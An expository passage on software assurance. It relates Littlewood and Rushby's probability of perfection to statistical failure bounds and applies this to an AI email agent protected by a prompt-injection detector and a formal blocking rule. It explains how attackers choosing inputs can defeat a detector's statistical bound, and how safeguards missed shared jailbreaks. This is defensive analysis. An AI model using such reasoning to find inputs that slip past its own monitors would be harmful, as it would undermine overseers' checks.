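Littlewood and Rushby put proofs and test results on one scale by treating a proof as evidence about the probability that a system is "perfect", meaning that it will never have a critical failure. A proof can raise this probability but not to 1, because the specification may be wrong. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, uses this probability to connect correctness, the aim of formal verification, with reliability, which matters for the system as a whole.

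The idea grew out of work on Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Britain with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. Assessors didn't think it was plausible to claim that something so complex was perfect, and instead required that the system fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be free of design faults.

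Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the backup is imperfect. Ignoring hardware breakdowns, the argument has three steps:

1. A perfect backup always works, so the reactor can fail to shut down only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect.

2. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.

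3. Whether the backup is perfect is a fixed fact about it, which doesn't depend on the particular demand. Given p_A and p_B, the two events are therefore independent, and the probability that both systems fail is at most p_A × p_B.

Multiplying the failure rates of two imperfect systems would not be valid, because both may fail on the same inputs, as the safeguards did when they missed the same jailbreaks.

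In practice, an assessor doesn't know p_A or p_B, and discovering one problem, such as a misunderstood requirement, could raise both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that could defeat both systems. With p_A = 1/1,000, p_B = 1/100 and C = 1/100,000, the total is about 2 in 100,000. If p_A and p_B were both 1/10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, because some doubt about its basic requirements always remains. This supports the argument that the guarantees differ in degree, since a better proof of the backup can't remove doubts about requirements that both systems share.

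#### What happens to the product under attack

Suppose the detector misses one random attack in 1,000 (p_A) and there is a 1% chance that the rule is imperfect (p_B). Leaving aside common causes of failure, the probability that a random attack gets past both is at most 1 in 100,000. But p_A is 1 in 1,000 only if attacks arrive at random. Littlewood and Rushby require tests to select cases with the same probabilities as real operation, and an attacker can choose which emails to send. If one email always gets past the detector, an attacker who finds it raises p_A to 1, and the bound rises to 1%. The attacker can't raise p_B by choosing a different email, because the rule was either perfect or imperfect before the email arrived.

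A 1% chance that a rule is imperfect is very different from a 1% failure rate. An agent with a 1% failure rate would fail about 100 times in 10,000 attacks. A rule with a 1% chance of being imperfect has a 99% chance of never failing, but if it does have a flaw, an attacker might exploit it repeatedly.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that a system's chance of running without failure is at least its probability of perfection, however long it runs. A failure rate sets no such lower bound. A system that fails on one demand in a million has a 37% chance of surviving a million demands and about a 0.005% chance of surviving ten million. Both guarantees can be expressed as probabilities, but one is the probability that the system will never fail and the other is the probability that it fails on a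 given demand.

#### Doubts about the number

Any particular value of p_B is hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience estimating such probabilities. They suggest that values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, and use the most cautious value in their example.

Researchers who developed the theory have made some of the strongest criticisms of it. Zhao and colleagues interpret p_B as a frequency by imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same task. The real program is one draw from this set, and p_B is the proportion of programs in the set that are imperfect. They acknowledge that readers may find this frequency less natural than how often a system fails, since nobody can observe more than a few such programs.

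Testing may also fail to raise confidence that a program is perfect. Zhao and colleagues report that, in the worst case allowed by an assessor's limited prior beliefs, this confidence doesn't rise even after an infinite number of successful tests. A program with an extremely low failure rate could pass as many tests as testers actually run, just as a perfect one would. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) defends similar worst-case calculations, which can give no assurance about future demands even for software that handled most past ones correctly. The paper argues that such a result correctly shows how weak the evidence is.

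Zhao and colleagues propose replacing perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that it makes no practical difference. Their reactor would face about 100 demands in 50 years, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands would give it a 99% chance of never failing in that time. This is reasonable for a reactor, whose emergencies aren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses, but much less reassuring for the email rule, because attackers look for inputs that make it fail. Quasi-perfection is easier to support with tests because it allows rare failures, but allowing them gives up perfection's protection against chosen inputs.

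The theory has also been hard to check. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) propose an experiment to test whether confidence that software has no faults justifies predicting that it won't fail. They explain that researchers can't evaluate assurance standards by counting the faults that assurance removes, because good developers should already have removed nearly all of them.

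A single fault found in testing disproves a claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the developer must then replace the whole channel. By contrast, one failure in 1,000 tests only raises a statistical bound from 0.3% to 0.47%.

The 1% for the email rule would therefore be a judgement, while the 0.3% for the detector comes from counting. But the company can use the 0.3% to predict the detector's performance next month only if it also judges that attackers won't change their methods.

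### One scale or several

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) sets out a framework for deciding, for each part of an engineering project, whether to use AI and what evidence to require. Options include accepting an AI's work if it passes a fixed check, accepting it under a statistical threshold, and leaving the decision to an authorised person. The statistical option requires a recurring population of cases, trusted labels and an AI system whose configuration stays the same. Tan argues that these arrangements provide different kinds of guarantee and that no overall ranking of them exists.

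Tan applied the framework to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI wrote a program that defined the part's shape, and the program passed all 23 fixed checks. The calculated stresses also looked acceptable, but the evidence that the calculation was accurate enough fell short of a standard set in advance. Tan therefore didn't count the stress criteria as passed and referred them to an engineer.

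The framework supports the view that the guarantees differ in kind, but Tan accepts much of the argument for degree. Every guarantee in the framework depends on valid inputs. Tan also distinguishes whether a checker is sound from whether the formal requirement captures what people wanted, and treats approving that requirement as a decision, not a proof.

The stronger reason to treat a proof and a test result as different in kind is that a proof covers every input in its set, whatever the attacker chooses. The lack of an overall ranking between them is weaker evidence. The company's rule covers every email but only one type of harm, while a general test of the agent covers many types of harm but only typical emails, so neither is better in every respect. But the same can be true of two statistical bounds, such as 0.1% on customer mail and 0.3% on prompt injections, or of two proofs with different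 specifications.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to putting statistical and formal guarantees on a common scale. It divides an agent's safety checks into three layers. The first checks the plan against the user's intentions and the applicable policies, the second checks whether conditions are suitable for acting, and the third monitors the actions themselves. Each layer has a contract of the form "if this assumption holds, then this property holds with at least this probability". Developers can verify each layer with a different method, and each layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption. If each of the three properties holds with probability at least 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%, even if their failures are correlated.

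This supports the argument for degree, because the same conditional form can accommodate different kinds of evidence. But Bensalem and colleagues focus mainly on safety, not attackers. They also list two open problems that apply directly to the email agent: how to estimate the probabilities from records that aren't i.i.d., and how to keep the contracts useful when conditions drift.

The NSF participants found it difficult to combine statistical guarantees with the verification of ordinary software. A proof about a larger system often needs each component to work every time, and an AI component that works 99.7% of the time doesn't meet that requirement. They also worried that designing for an exaggerated worst case could make a system so cautious that it became less safe.

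The email company can avoid part of this difficulty by having the rule block outside email even when the detector fails. The proof then doesn't depend on the detector's miss rate. If the company instead lets the agent email outsiders whenever the detector finds nothing suspicious, the safety of those emails depends on the detector's 0.3% bound, and an outsider can again violate the bound's main premise by writing a new kind of attack.
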